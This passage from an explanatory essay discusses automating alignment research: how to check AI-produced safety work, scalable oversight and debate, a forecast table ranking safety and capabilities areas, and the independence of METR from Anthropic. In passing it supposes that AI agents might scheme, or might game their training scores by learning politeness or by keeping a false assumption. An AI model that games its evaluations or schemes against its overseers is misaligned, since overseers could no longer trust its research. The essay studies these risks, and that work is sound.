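This has already worked on a small scale. The Alignment Research Center studies ways to estimate a computation's average output from its structure, without running it on many random inputs. With random sampling, the expected squared error after n samples is proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The center's researchers conjectured that a method based on structure could always keep the corresponding sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports methods that achieve this for several kinds of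 problem. But an internal OpenAI model disproved the general conjecture by finding a counterexample.

Researchers can check a proof written by a model without trusting the model's judgement, but they still have to decide which theorems would make an AI system safer.

Another reply is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design a new experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues object that this training is only as good as the existing tests. If those tests score polite answers as honest, the agent will learn to predict politeness. Models have become good at writing, another fuzzy task, but this is weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly, because people can usually recognise good writing.

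Carlsmith is more hopeful. He distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. People trust a calculator with sums they can't do because it is right about the sums they can do. Similarly, researchers could study how an AI's reliability changes as tasks become harder to check. Carlsmith thinks such experiments could be extremely powerful if the AI isn't scheming, even if researchers understand little about its internals. Bowkis and colleagues reply that researchers can't measure how well a skill carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate the results.

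Researchers can partly test who is right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the answers are known but the agents have not seen them. They also suggest having non-experts review agents' work on tasks that only experts can judge. If agents trained on easier tasks gave good answers in both tests, Carlsmith's optimism would be better founded. But in both tests some human can eventually recognise a correct answer, which may not be true of the hardest questions about very capable systems.

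A third reply is to split a hard judgement into easier ones, an approach called scalable oversight. In AI debate, for instance, two models argue about a claim until the disagreement comes down to one point that a person can judge. This works well if the claim is a chain of deductions, since one invalid step refutes it. But many parts of a safety assessment are probabilities. A person might still have to decide how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, and experts could disagree. The parts also depend on one another, so people could judge each one correctly and still combine them wrongly, as in the example of the ten studies. Carlsmith doubts that such techniques could help ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory.

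Bowkis and colleagues propose reducing the amount of evidence so that reviewers can examine it thoroughly. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies, and its score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. However, if all the original conclusions relied on one false assumption, the agent would score well by preserving that assumption in the new studies.

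### Which research will speed up first?

Carlsmith's three kinds of research ("number-go-up", normal science and conceptual research) differ in how quickly and reliably researchers learn they are wrong. He expects AI agents to automate the more empirical parts of alignment research first. They could then run a huge number of experiments on oversight, generalisation and the detection of scheming, which would make it easier to trust them with conceptual work.

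A reader objected that normal science can also hide wrong assumptions in its measurements. In interpretability, for example, researchers spent years building on a doubtful conclusion about neurons. Carlsmith answers that much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results and companies will have commercial reasons to solve the same problem. This is a good reason to expect better methods eventually, but a weaker reason to expect them in time. Carlsmith himself worries that automation of science in general may come too late to help with alignment.

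*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to forecast the order in which AI will speed up different areas of research tenfold, so that a field makes ten years' progress in one. The author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers meaning that AI can speed up the area more easily. The table gives the weight of each factor and the average rating for each group.

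| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk from scheming AIs | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data for training | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
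| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

These are the overall scores for the ten areas:

| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software that turns models into agents | 7.35 |
| Control of untrusted AI | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Creating and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Post-training methods | 6.21 |
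| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |

Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area. The exception is pre-training algorithms, where progress depends heavily on computing power.

Almost all of the difference comes from feedback. Without that factor, the averages would be about 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities, because safety's smaller need for computing power roughly cancels its other disadvantages. If the ratings are right, better ways to check safety research would do more to close the gap than better training data or stronger commercial incentives.

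The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. The ratings combine the author's own judgements with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and the result is sensitive to the weights. The model also leaves out how easily researchers can divide work among many agents, and what happens if people move between fields. AI might become good at everything at nearly the same time, which would make the order matter less. One reader pointed out that the capabilities areas all belong to today's approach to AI, although some of the biggest past advances came from new ideas. The forecast does not independently confirm Carlsmith's view, because the author took the emphasis on feedback partly from him.

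The forecast also rates each area as a whole, which hides large differences within it. Alignment theory has the lowest score mainly because its feedback rating is only 1.38. A rating of 9 would be more reasonable for a precise conjecture like the one OpenAI's model disproved. That change alone would raise the score from 4.04 to 6.26, slightly above post-training methods. The rest of alignment theory would stay near the bottom until somebody found precise questions for it too.

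### Institutions that can use the results

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers limit useful progress in alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It rejects the idea that alignment research will automatically speed up as AI becomes more capable. Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

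If a review board can approve ten results a month, it can approve only 60 in six months, whether agents produce a hundred or ten thousand. Smarter agents might make each result easier to check, but somebody still needs the authority to approve it, access to the evidence and the power to delay a release. Organisations may need more than six months to arrange this, so they would have to start before the agents are ready.

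In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. After Gyges wrote this in September, Anthropic answered part of the criticism by publishing terms that gave up its veto over METR's reports. Hiring could solve the staff shortage, but METR would still need a law, or a contract that Anthropic could not end at will, to guarantee its access when Anthropic disliked its conclusions.

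Companies could also decide in advance how to divide their best models between safety and capabilities. The piece that gives the tenfold forecast suggests using each new model only for safety research for its first month, and reserving a fixed share of computing power for automated safety work. Safety researchers outside the companies could prepare by writing detailed project proposals and publishing their failed experiments, which agents could learn from. Carlsmith adds that even agents as good as the best human researchers might not be given enough time or computing power to finish the work, so he wants companies to be able to slow capabilities research.
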